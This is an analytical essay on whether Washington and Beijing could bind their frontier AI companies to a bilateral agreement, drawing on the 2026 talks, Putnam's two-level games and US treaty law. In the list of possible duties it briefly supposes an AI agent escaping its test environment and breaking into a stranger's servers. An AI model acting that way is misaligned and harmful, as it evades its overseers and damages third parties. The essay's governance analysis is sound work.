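# Whether the US and Chinese governments can bind their own frontier AI companies

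## What the two governments have agreed, and what companies would have to do

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems are based in the United States and China. In 2026 the two governments resumed official talks about the dangers of those systems after a gap of two years. So far they have promised to keep talking and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong. A later agreement could go much further, for instance by setting shared rules on testing or limits on what anyone may build.

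When Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap nuclear missiles, each government owned the missiles. An AI agreement would cover models that neither government owns. The models sit in data centres that private companies own or rent, and the people who understand them work for those companies. If a president promises that a dangerous model will stay off the market, a company that didn't sign the agreement has to keep it off. The promise is therefore only as reliable as the government's ability to make its own companies comply, and it isn't obvious that either government has that ability.

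The companies in question are the frontier developers, meaning those that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. These are the main ones:

| Company | Country | Models | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | For-profit company under the control of a nonprofit foundation; Microsoft is a large shareholder |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose); Amazon and Google hold minority stakes |
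| Google | US | Gemini | Subsidiary of Alphabet, whose shares trade publicly |
| Meta | US | Muse, earlier Llama | Publicly traded; its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes |
| xAI | US | Grok | Part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | E-commerce group whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong |
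| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM | Came out of Tsinghua University; trades in Hong Kong, with state-backed funds among its shareholders |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Start-up with Alibaba among its investors |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | Private; its founders, staff and outside investment funds hold the shares |

Neither government owns any of these outright, though Beijing has ways of steering a company that don't depend on owning it.

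### The record of 2026

Before this year, the two governments had last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that there were no more for two years, and urged both sides to make the next attempt productive (Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*).

The attempt began with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026, which the two governments described differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths, and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but includes nothing on AI. Four days after the visit ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government probably didn't dispute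 this, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the trip's three most important achievements, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

In May the two governments agreed to talk, and the talks began in September. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents; the negotiators left export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry afterwards called this the two sides' "first dialogue on AI" and placed it under their existing trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng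 run that mechanism, which also handles tariffs and soybeans, and the ministry has confirmed that they lead the AI dialogue too (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

Xi Jinping was in Washington that same week, and the White House published the results of his visit late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and would have a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". A short Chinese bulletin, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also reports a dialogue, a next round in November and a channel for incidents.

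The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, but Xinhua's bulletin uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The two governments disagree more seriously about whether their dialogue should lead to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Guo, at the foreign ministry in Beijing, called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology, as Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

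The two governments had also agreed to a channel for incidents without publicly defining an incident. Stan pointed out that the fact sheet has no definition, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had explained what notice each side would give the other. Bessent has at least named some possible topics for discussion: autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

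He gave his fullest account of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, and he repeated that there would be a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (VOA, 2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

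Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the Chinese readout, relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the readout, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI. The readout gives no details of how they would cooperate.

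American officials then claimed more. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military actions autonomously (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). That would be a real but vague commitment, and it would bind armies rather than companies. It appears in no written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The same day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when anyone would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, so it seems unwise to read much into the word "guardrails".

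The September agreement looked, if anything, softer by the time the two presidents met in Shenzhen. In September, the White House wrote that the two countries "agreed to establish" an incident channel. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether the earlier agreements turned into working arrangements. That was still unclear at the end of November. The next chance to settle it was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two presidents planned to meet for the fourth time that year.

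None of this yet obliges a company to do anything. The dialogue commits officials to meet, and the channel, once it exists, would commit the two governments to notify each other. The published terms don't name any company or set any duties, deadlines or penalties for companies.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule puts new obligations on the businesses that own and rent out those chips, but it is not part of any deal. Washington imposed it alone, as a measure against China, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures.

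### Five things a company might have to do

If the two governments wanted a deal that applied to their AI companies, they could plausibly make five kinds of commitment. Each would be, in effect, an instruction that someone receives.

1. Reporting incidents. A company is testing an AI agent, the agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into a stranger's servers, and the company has three days to tell a named government office what happened and which model did it.
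2. Giving the government access to test a model before release. The company hands a nearly finished model to government evaluators a month before launch, perhaps with its safety filters off, and answers their questions about what they find.
3. Securing model weights and controlling who may use a model. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model; whoever holds them and enough computing power can run it. The company has to keep them on machines that only a few employees can reach, and check who its customers are before it lets them use the most dangerous capabilities.
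4. Withholding or withdrawing a model. The company has spent a fortune on a finished model and may not sell it. Or it is selling the model already, and has to switch it off for everyone who relies on it.
5. Limiting or stopping training. The company may not start a training run above a set amount of computation, or has to halt one halfway and leave the work unfinished.

The September and November talks touch on only the first items in this list. For the incident channel to work, companies would have to report incidents to their governments. Bessent mentioned testing before release in his speech, but as a practice for officials to compare notes on, which would not require any company to submit a model for testing. The two governments have announced no joint commitments on securing weights, withholding models or limiting training.

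The list runs roughly from easy to hard to enforce, mostly because of how much a company loses by complying. An incident report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, and possibly a lawsuit. A month of government testing delays a launch. A ban on selling a finished model eliminates the income that was supposed to pay for it. A limit on training threatens the company's ability to compete on the next model, which for a start-up may be most of what its investors paid for. Companies will usually comply reluctantly if they stand to lose a few days, but one that stands to lose its business has strong reasons to lobby, sue, stall, move the work abroad or cheat, and its competitors in the other country would benefit if it complied.

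The commitments also differ in how much monitoring they need. A launch without the required testing is easy to catch because the launch is public. Security for model weights is harder to monitor, since the company has to protect them every day from both thieves and careless staff, and one leaked copy is enough to defeat the purpose. A limit on training has to hold in every data centre the company can use, including rented ones, and the enforcer needs to know what the chips there are computing. Because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, a busy data centre is weak evidence of a violation, and the best evidence of compliance is in the company's own records.

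The order isn't strict. It is easier to check that a company has taken a model off sale than that it guards its weights well, because anyone can try to buy access, but outsiders can't see how good the security is until it fails. Trying to buy access would not, however, reveal whether the company still uses the model internally. The order also differs for companies that publish open weights, which anyone may download and nobody can then recall. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot have all released important models this way. A duty to secure weights would require them to give up a central part of how they do business, and they would be unable to comply with a duty to withdraw a model they had already published.

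### Getting compliance, and showing it

There are two separate things to ask about each of these commitments, and people often run them together.

Deliverability is whether a government that wants to comply with an agreement can get its companies to do so. Deliverability fails when the government is sincere but its companies still don't comply, for example because it has no legal power to give the order, a court blocks the order, or local officials ignore violations. A government that signs in bad faith and tells its companies to carry on is cheating, which is a different problem.

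Observability is whether the other government can tell that the companies have complied.

A government may be able to make its companies comply with an agreement even if the other government can't verify that they have, and the reverse is also possible. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to stop a training run and Alibaba stopped it that evening, China would have fully complied. But the data centre might look the same from Washington as it had the day before, and American officials who couldn't see the difference would have little reason to hold back their own companies. If the agreement instead required an American company to take a model off the market, it would quickly be obvious whether the company had done so, but the president might not have the authority to make it comply.

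Even the modest incident channel runs into both problems. If it opened and a year passed without an alert from China, Washington couldn't tell whether there had been nothing to report, a company had hidden an incident from Beijing, or Beijing had known about one and decided not to report it.

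## Bargaining abroad and at home at the same time

Analysts who model an AI agreement between the United States and China often treat each country as a single player that decides whether to keep its word. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes, as one approach, treating the most important nations as rational actors and assigning a utility to each thing they might want. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two states or blocs, either of which can leave the agreement and resume racing, and considers which kind of agreement would give the first to leave the smallest advantage. These models are useful for thinking about cheating, but they assume that a player always carries out its decisions. Real governments sometimes fail to do so, and a government that has to act through private companies can fail in many ways.

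The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, offered a model with room for that kind of failure.

### Two tables

Putnam started from an unusually successful economic summit in Bonn in 1978. Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to try for 7% growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The three governments did nearly all of what they had agreed to. Putnam found that in each country a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it through alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant to the end but privately favoured the stimulus.

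Putnam described simultaneous bargaining abroad and at home as a two-level game. At Level I, national leaders or their negotiators bargain with foreign counterparts and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, people in each country, including legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's advisers, decide whether to go along with it. A sensible move at one level can be ruinous at the other. In practice the levels overlap, since negotiators consult people at home before they start and drop ideas that they expect to be rejected there.

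Putnam called the domestic step ratification. The term covers any domestic approval or cooperation, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect, and a Senate vote is only one example. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Ratification doesn't have to be democratic either. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

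A country's win-set is all the agreements that would win approval from the domestic actors whose consent is required. These actors compare a proposed deal with having no deal, rather than with the deal they would have preferred, and they can't amend it without reopening the talks abroad. Two countries can agree only on terms that lie in both win-sets. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but domestic politics in one capital or the other blocked each one. Putnam concluded that the two win-sets didn't overlap at all.

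People who would lose little if the talks collapsed can be picky about a deal, which makes the win-set smaller. Putnam thought this made large, self-sufficient countries like the United States hard to bargain with. Voting rules also affect the size of a win-set. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one, and the win-set is almost certainly smaller than it would be under a simple majority. Party discipline enlarges a win-set, and so does a government's independence from domestic pressure in general.

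Negotiators can also win domestic support by offering something in return. Carter's White House offered public works projects to help win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal Treaty. Foreign governments can do something similar with their concessions, and Putnam thought they should judge a concession by how many votes it changes in the other country. An international deal can also offer people something that no domestic bargain could, such as export jobs that depend on growth abroad, in return for dropping their opposition to something else. Bessent and He run the AI dialogue alongside talks on tariffs and soybeans, so they could at least try this kind of exchange. Foreign pressure sometimes increases domestic support too, though Putnam expected it to backfire more often when it comes from a country people see as an adversary.

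A divided country can be easier to negotiate with than a united one. Putnam imagined two possible agreements, A and B, each of which needs a majority to prefer it to no agreement. If 45% of people would accept only A, 45% only B, and 10% either, both agreements would pass with 55%. If 90% would accept only A and 10% either, only A would pass, leaving foreign negotiators with one option instead of two. Division helps in this example because people at home want different things. When they want the same thing and disagree only about how hard to push for it, division mostly helps hardliners block a deal.

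Leaders can block an agreement because of their own preferences, even when their country would accept it. Putnam cited evidence that perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate in 1919 would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted those reservations, but Woodrow Wilson refused. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, went further and used archival evidence from those talks to challenge Putnam's account of leaders who bargain abroad with domestic constituencies in mind. So even if Congress wanted a strict AI agreement, Trump's dislike of anything that would "control or stifle" the technology could prevent one.

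### Promises a government can't keep

Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement because it expects to gain by cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it can't secure compliance at home. An example of involuntary defection comes from the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, when American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price and Congress then failed to approve the change. Similarly, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, couldn't keep a promise he had made to Richard Nixon about textiles.

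Other governments can find it hard to tell involuntary defection from cheating, and a government that cheats has a motive to claim that it couldn't comply. Involuntary defection also requires someone to misjudge domestic politics, because negotiators who knew exactly what each country would accept wouldn't sign a deal that was bound to fail. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996) turned Putnam's metaphor into a formal model and found that incomplete information about domestic actors was crucial to explaining failed ratification. Such information is often poor. Putnam reported that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries.

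Governments can prepare for this in advance. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the Germans, to help persuade them that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but doing it by 1981 was feasible. After the American Selling Price fiasco, Congress passed a trade law in 1974 that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future deals.

### A worked example

The numbers from here to the end of the trust calculation are invented to illustrate the reasoning. They aren't estimates for either country.

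Possible AI agreements can be rated for strictness from 0, where companies carry on as they like, to 10, where they stop training new models. Suppose the American president can make companies comply with anything from 0 to 3 using only his existing powers, and anything from 0 to 6 together with Congress. Suppose also that Beijing will accept anything from 2 to 8, because it thinks weaker terms aren't worth signing and stricter ones would require it to give up too much.

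| Strictness | President alone can deliver | President and Congress can deliver | China accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No deal |
| 2 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deal possible without Congress |
| Above 3, up to 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Deal possible only with Congress |
| Above 6, up to 8 | No | No | Yes | Beijing would sign, but Washington couldn't deliver |
| Above 8 | No | No | No | No deal |

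Now suppose the president signs at 5 without going to Congress, and Beijing accepts. He orders American companies to comply, but his authority only extends to 3, so a company sues and wins, or simply refuses to go further. China has promised 5 and gets 3 in return. The president may have meant to keep the terms, which would make this involuntary defection, but Beijing sees American companies breaking them and may well conclude that he never meant to. If China complied in the meantime, its companies have been working under tighter limits than their American competitors.

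A small win-set makes a deal harder to reach, but it can help a negotiator get better terms. Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands." Suppose Washington wants loose terms and Beijing wants strict ones, and the president's win-set runs from 0 to 3 while China's runs from 2 to 8. The president can truthfully tell Beijing that he can't deliver anything above 3 on his own. Beijing can't credibly reply that it needs at least 5, because it would accept 2 and has no domestic excuse for refusing. If the Americans know this, they can hold out for something between 2 and 3, at the bottom of the Chinese range.

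China would do better if its leadership visibly couldn't accept anything below 3. The only deal available without Congress would then be at exactly 3, the strictest that this president can deliver alone. If the Chinese minimum rose to 4, there would be no deal unless he went to Congress. Putnam thought dictatorships were generally weaker in this respect, since their diplomats can't easily claim that public opinion or a legislature rules out a bad deal. This is consistent with Iida's model, in which two sides that both face domestic constraints reach relatively equal bargains.

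This argument holds only if Washington is the side that wants looser terms. If it wanted strict terms, its limits at home wouldn't help it bargain, because a president who wants a strictness of 6 gains nothing by explaining that he can't go above 3.

### How much trust signing requires

Suppose that mutual compliance is worth 3 to each country, having no deal is worth 0, and being the only one to comply is worth -2. If a state intends to comply and believes that the other will comply with probability *p*, it can expect to get

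3*p* - 2(1 - *p*) = 5*p* - 2

from signing. This is positive only when *p* is greater than 0.4, so the state should sign only if it puts the other's compliance above 40%.

That probability has to cover the president's ability to comply as well as his willingness. Say Beijing is 90% sure that he wants to comply, but thinks he has only a 40% chance of getting American companies to do so if he tries. Then *p* is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and signing is worth -0.2. Beijing shouldn't sign, even though it trusts the president's intentions. It might sign if Washington added a concession worth more than 0.2, perhaps on tariffs. Beijing therefore has a reason to exaggerate its doubts, as Putnam pointed out, because a doubtful partner can ask for a more generous offer.

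In general, the threshold is the loss from complying alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from mutual compliance. If that loss were 6 instead of 2, as it might be with a halt to training, the threshold would rise to 67%. If each side could spot a violation and stop complying quickly, the loss might be only 0.5, and the threshold would fall to about 14%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats countries' ability to verify each other's compliance, rather than take it on trust, as central to such agreements. One reason, as the arithmetic shows, is that better monitoring can make a deal worth signing even if neither government gets any better at enforcing it.

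The calculation leaves out the temptation to sign and then cheat while the other side complies. If cheating were worth more than 3, a high *p* would strengthen that temptation.

### Do democracies make better promises?

The American constraints in the example made a deal harder to deliver, but some political scientists argue that such constraints make a country's commitments more believable. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers politically at home, and the damage grows as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon called this damage audience costs. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their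 intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

Charles Lipson and Brett Ashley Leeds, among others, have made a related case about agreements. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) describes a broader body of research, according to which democracies borrow money more easily and cooperate more because they can tie their hands more effectively than dictatorships can. He traces this research, audience costs and Putnam's win-sets back to Schelling.

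Jessica Weeks objected that an audience doesn't have to be an electorate. A politburo or a junta can serve as one if its members can coordinate to remove the leader, they dislike seeing him back down, and foreigners can tell he is vulnerable. She tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. A low rate suggests that the target believed the threat. After controlling for factors such as relative power and distance, she found a predicted rate of about 27% for threats from democracies, about the same for those from single-party states, and 48% for those from personalist regimes, where one leader controls the security services and senior appointments.

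On this evidence, single-party rule doesn't in itself put Beijing at a disadvantage. But the more Xi personally controls promotions and the security services, the more China resembles the regimes whose threats foreigners doubted.

*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) describes how Beijing can show that it faces pressure at home. Nationalist protests are risky and hard to repress, so when the government allows them, it makes concessions harder for itself and its tough stance more believable. By contrast, repressing them signals that the government will use political capital at home for the sake of cooperation abroad, according to ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, which describes Weiss's book on the subject.

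It isn't clear how much of this carries over to AI. Fearon and Weeks studied threats in military crises, whereas an AI agreement is a promise to restrain one's own companies. An American president might not lose any votes by breaking it, and some voters would approve. Audience costs also affect only a leader's willingness to keep a promise. In the worked example, a president whose career depended on delivering 5 still couldn't deliver more than 3.

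Reiter doubts that governments bind themselves much, at least over war. He argues that leaders are so afraid of fighting the wrong war that they keep a way out, and that every alliance since 1945 has had language flexible enough to allow this. He doesn't extend the claim to all other commitments, where he expects governments to weigh credibility against flexibility case by case. A government that feared losing an AI race would also have good reason to want a way out of its commitments.

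### Can't comply, or won't

Scholars of international law have long disagreed about why states break treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally comply, and that violations usually result from ambiguous terms, a lack of capacity, or circumstances that changed after signing, rather than from calculated cheating. It recommends that other countries respond by clarifying the rules and helping the violator meet them instead of punishing it.

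Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance is mostly high but disagreed with this lesson. States often choose to write shallow treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with those treaties is poor evidence about compliance with deep ones, where a state has more to gain by cheating. On the invented scale, if companies already behave at a strictness of 2 because their customers expect it, they will comply with a treaty set at 2 without changing their behavior. By the same reasoning, several years of prompt incident reports wouldn't show that either government could enforce a limit on training.

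The two explanations are hard to separate for an AI agreement. A government may lack the capacity to enforce a deal because its companies have so much to gain by resisting. Clearer terms and a better-staffed regulator, the help Chayes and Chayes had in mind, would be useful, but the government would also need penalties that its companies take seriously. The temptation to cheat that worried Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would lie with the companies as much as with the government.

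### Companies have to carry out the deal

Putnam explained his idea with a simplified negotiation whose domestic stage ends in a yes-or-no decision. His broad definition of ratification leaves room for groups that have to cooperate afterwards, like the unions in the austerity case, but he still treats a win-set as the set of agreements that would win a vote. AI companies would have to accept a deal and then carry it out every day for years, often where officials can't see them. Whether a company lobbied for or against a law may not predict how well it will obey it.

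This exposes a gap in the worked example, whose American figures describe what Washington can deliver but whose Chinese figures describe only what Beijing would accept. Suppose Chinese companies would in practice comply only up to 4, another invented figure. Beijing would still sign at 6, Congress might pass the necessary law, and China would then be the one to defect involuntarily. Beijing looked easy to bargain with because it would accept a wide range of terms, but it would be unable to carry out some of them.

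A majority is enough to win a vote in a legislature, but a single company can undermine a limit on training even if most others comply. If four out of five American frontier developers respect the limit and the fifth ignores it, the four lose ground to a competitor, and China doesn't get the restraint it bargained for.

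## How an American promise abroad becomes a duty on a company

An international limit on AI training legally binds an American company only if the limit is part of American law, and a president's signature on an international agreement usually doesn't make it so. The United States can therefore owe China a duty under international law to observe a limit that no American court would enforce against an American company.

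### Four kinds of promise

International lawyers call any agreement between states a treaty if the states intend it to have legal effect, as Kirgis (1997) explained in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. American lawyers use the word only for an agreement that goes to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. If the Senate consents, the president still decides whether to ratify.

A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. Congress usually approves trade deals this way, and it did the same for Richard Nixon's 1972 interim agreement with Moscow on strategic missiles. The process can be fast. Trump signed the act that implemented his trade deal with Mexico and Canada in January 2020, seven weeks after the three governments had settled its final revisions.

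An executive agreement can bind the United States without the Senate's consent, according to Mulligan's (2018) report for Congress, *International Law and Agreements*. Presidents make some of these agreements under authority from a statute or an earlier treaty, and others on their own constitutional authority.

Governments can also make a political commitment, which isn't legally binding. The Obama administration considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to be one. The AI arrangement of September 2026 looks like another, since neither government has published a text that appears binding.

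| Route | Who in Washington must consent | Does it bind a company by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, and the president | Only if the treaty is self-executing, which is unlikely for detailed duties on business |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Both houses and the president | Only if Congress writes duties for companies into the law |
| Executive agreement | The president | Generally not, unless a statute already lets him give the order |
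| Political commitment | The president, or an official acting for him | No |

Presidents must disclose most of these arrangements to Congress. Since September 2023, the amended Case-Zablocki Act, a 1972 law on reporting international agreements, has required the State Department to send Congress the texts of new executive agreements every month, with the legal authority for each. The Act also covers non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, except those made under defence or intelligence authorities. It would probably cover a written arrangement with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Congress would then receive the text but wouldn't vote on it, and companies would have no new duties.

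### A promise that Texas refused to keep

In 1993 José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston. An international treaty required the police to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they didn't, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín's. President George W. Bush then told state courts in a memorandum to carry out the ruling.

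Texas refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with it in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's memorandum was enforceable federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary in *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment*. Texas executed Medellín that August. The United States had broken an obligation that its president had tried to keep, a clear case of involuntary defection, although the party that refused was a state and not a company.

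Medellín's case depended on the difference between two types of treaty. A self-executing treaty becomes domestic law as soon as the United States ratifies it, and courts can apply it directly. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States internationally, but courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes implementing legislation, a statute that turns the international obligation into domestic duties. In the relevant clause of the UN Charter, each member undertakes to comply with the international court's decisions. The justices read this as a promise of future action by governments rather than an instruction to judges.

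The Court decides which type a treaty is mainly by reading its text for signs of what the president who negotiated it and the Senate that consented to it intended. A clause letting foreigners inherit land can be self-executing, since a judge can apply it as written. A clause obliging each country to "ensure that frontier models undergo testing" probably wouldn't be, because someone would still have to decide which models count, who tests them, and what happens to a company that refuses.

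Negotiators could try to write all of that into the treaty, but lawyers generally agree that a treaty can't create a federal crime or spend public money without an act of Congress. Congress would still have to enact any criminal penalties and fund inspectors' salaries. The Senate could also consent on condition that the treaty not be self-executing, as it has often done.

### How far a president can go alone

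In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers were about to strike, and he feared the army would run out of weapons. No statute gave him this power, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar one in 1947. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled for them, 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

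Courts still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in his separate opinion in that case:

1. When Congress has authorised the president's action, expressly or by implication, his power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he is in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on the circumstances.
3. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its weakest, and he wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

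Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category, for presidential acts that conflict with the will of Congress. In *Medellín* the Court put Bush's memorandum there too, because the Senate had consented to a treaty that wasn't self-executing and the president was trying to enforce it as if it were. If the Senate consented to an AI treaty that wasn't self-executing, the president would therefore still need a statute before he could order a company to stop a training run.

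The president's lawyers would no doubt cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the strongest precedent for carrying out a foreign deal at an American company's expense. To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power station. The firm had obtained a court order holding Iranian assets as security for the debt. The government cancelled that order and suspended the claim.

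The Supreme Court upheld both measures, but for different reasons. An emergency-powers statute plainly let the president cancel the hold on Iranian assets. He had no statutory authority to suspend the claim itself, but the Court allowed it because presidents had settled citizens' claims against foreign governments for well over a century and Congress had accepted the practice.

Applying this to AI would be a stretch. Dames & Moore lost a lawsuit against a foreign government and got another tribunal in exchange, but it could continue its engineering work. A frontier developer ordered to stop training would lose the use of its own computers in its own country, and presidents have no long history of imposing that by executive agreement with Congress's acquiescence. The Court in *Medellín* also treated the claims cases as a narrow group that rested on a long history of presidents settling claims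 in this way. The AI company's lawyers would cite the steel mills case, and they would probably have the stronger argument.

Even an implementing statute may not reach as far as prosecutors or regulators want. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the international ban on chemical weapons. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices threw out the conviction, six of them because Congress hadn't made it clear enough that the law covered purely local crimes. The other three thought the law did cover Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional for that reason.

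Frontier developers sell their models across the country, so Congress could almost certainly regulate them under its ordinary power over interstate commerce, with or without a treaty. *Bond* matters more here for how it read the statute. The parallel is loose, because the Court was protecting the states' role in policing local crime, which wouldn't be at stake with a data centre. Still, if Congress wanted officials to be able to halt a training run, it would be wise to say so explicitly in the statute.

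### International inspectors in American companies

The United States has twice made private companies admit international inspectors, once for chemicals and once for civil nuclear work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country's civil nuclear industry and more access to it.

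| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| US signature | 13 January 1993 | 12 June 1998 |
| Senate consent | 24 April 1997 | 31 March 2004 |
| US ratification | 25 April 1997 | 30 December 2008 |
| Implementing act | 21 October 1998 | 18 December 2006 |
| Regulations for industry | 30 December 1999 | 31 October 2008 |
| First industry reports due | 30 March 2000 | 1 December 2008 |
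| Signature to first reports | 7 years 2 months | Almost 10 years 6 months |
| Senate consent to first reports | 2 years 11 months | 4 years 8 months |

The dates for the chemical weapons treaty, from ratification onwards, come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The dates for the nuclear protocol come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), except the ratification date, which comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2009).

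The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before passing a law that required companies to give the government the information the OPCW needed, and the treaty took effect four days later. The United States owed its first industry declarations by July 1997 and spent more than two years in what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* called technical non-compliance. The OPCW had scheduled American inspections for 1999 and had to move some of them to other countries, whose governments resented it. By May 2000, when inspections were due to start in the United States, the OPCW had already carried out more than 300 elsewhere, some at foreign subsidiaries of American companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month*, 2000).

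The delay was especially awkward for the Senate because its 1997 resolution had insisted on strict compliance by every member, "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". Under that standard, a member's inability to comply did not excuse its failure to do so.

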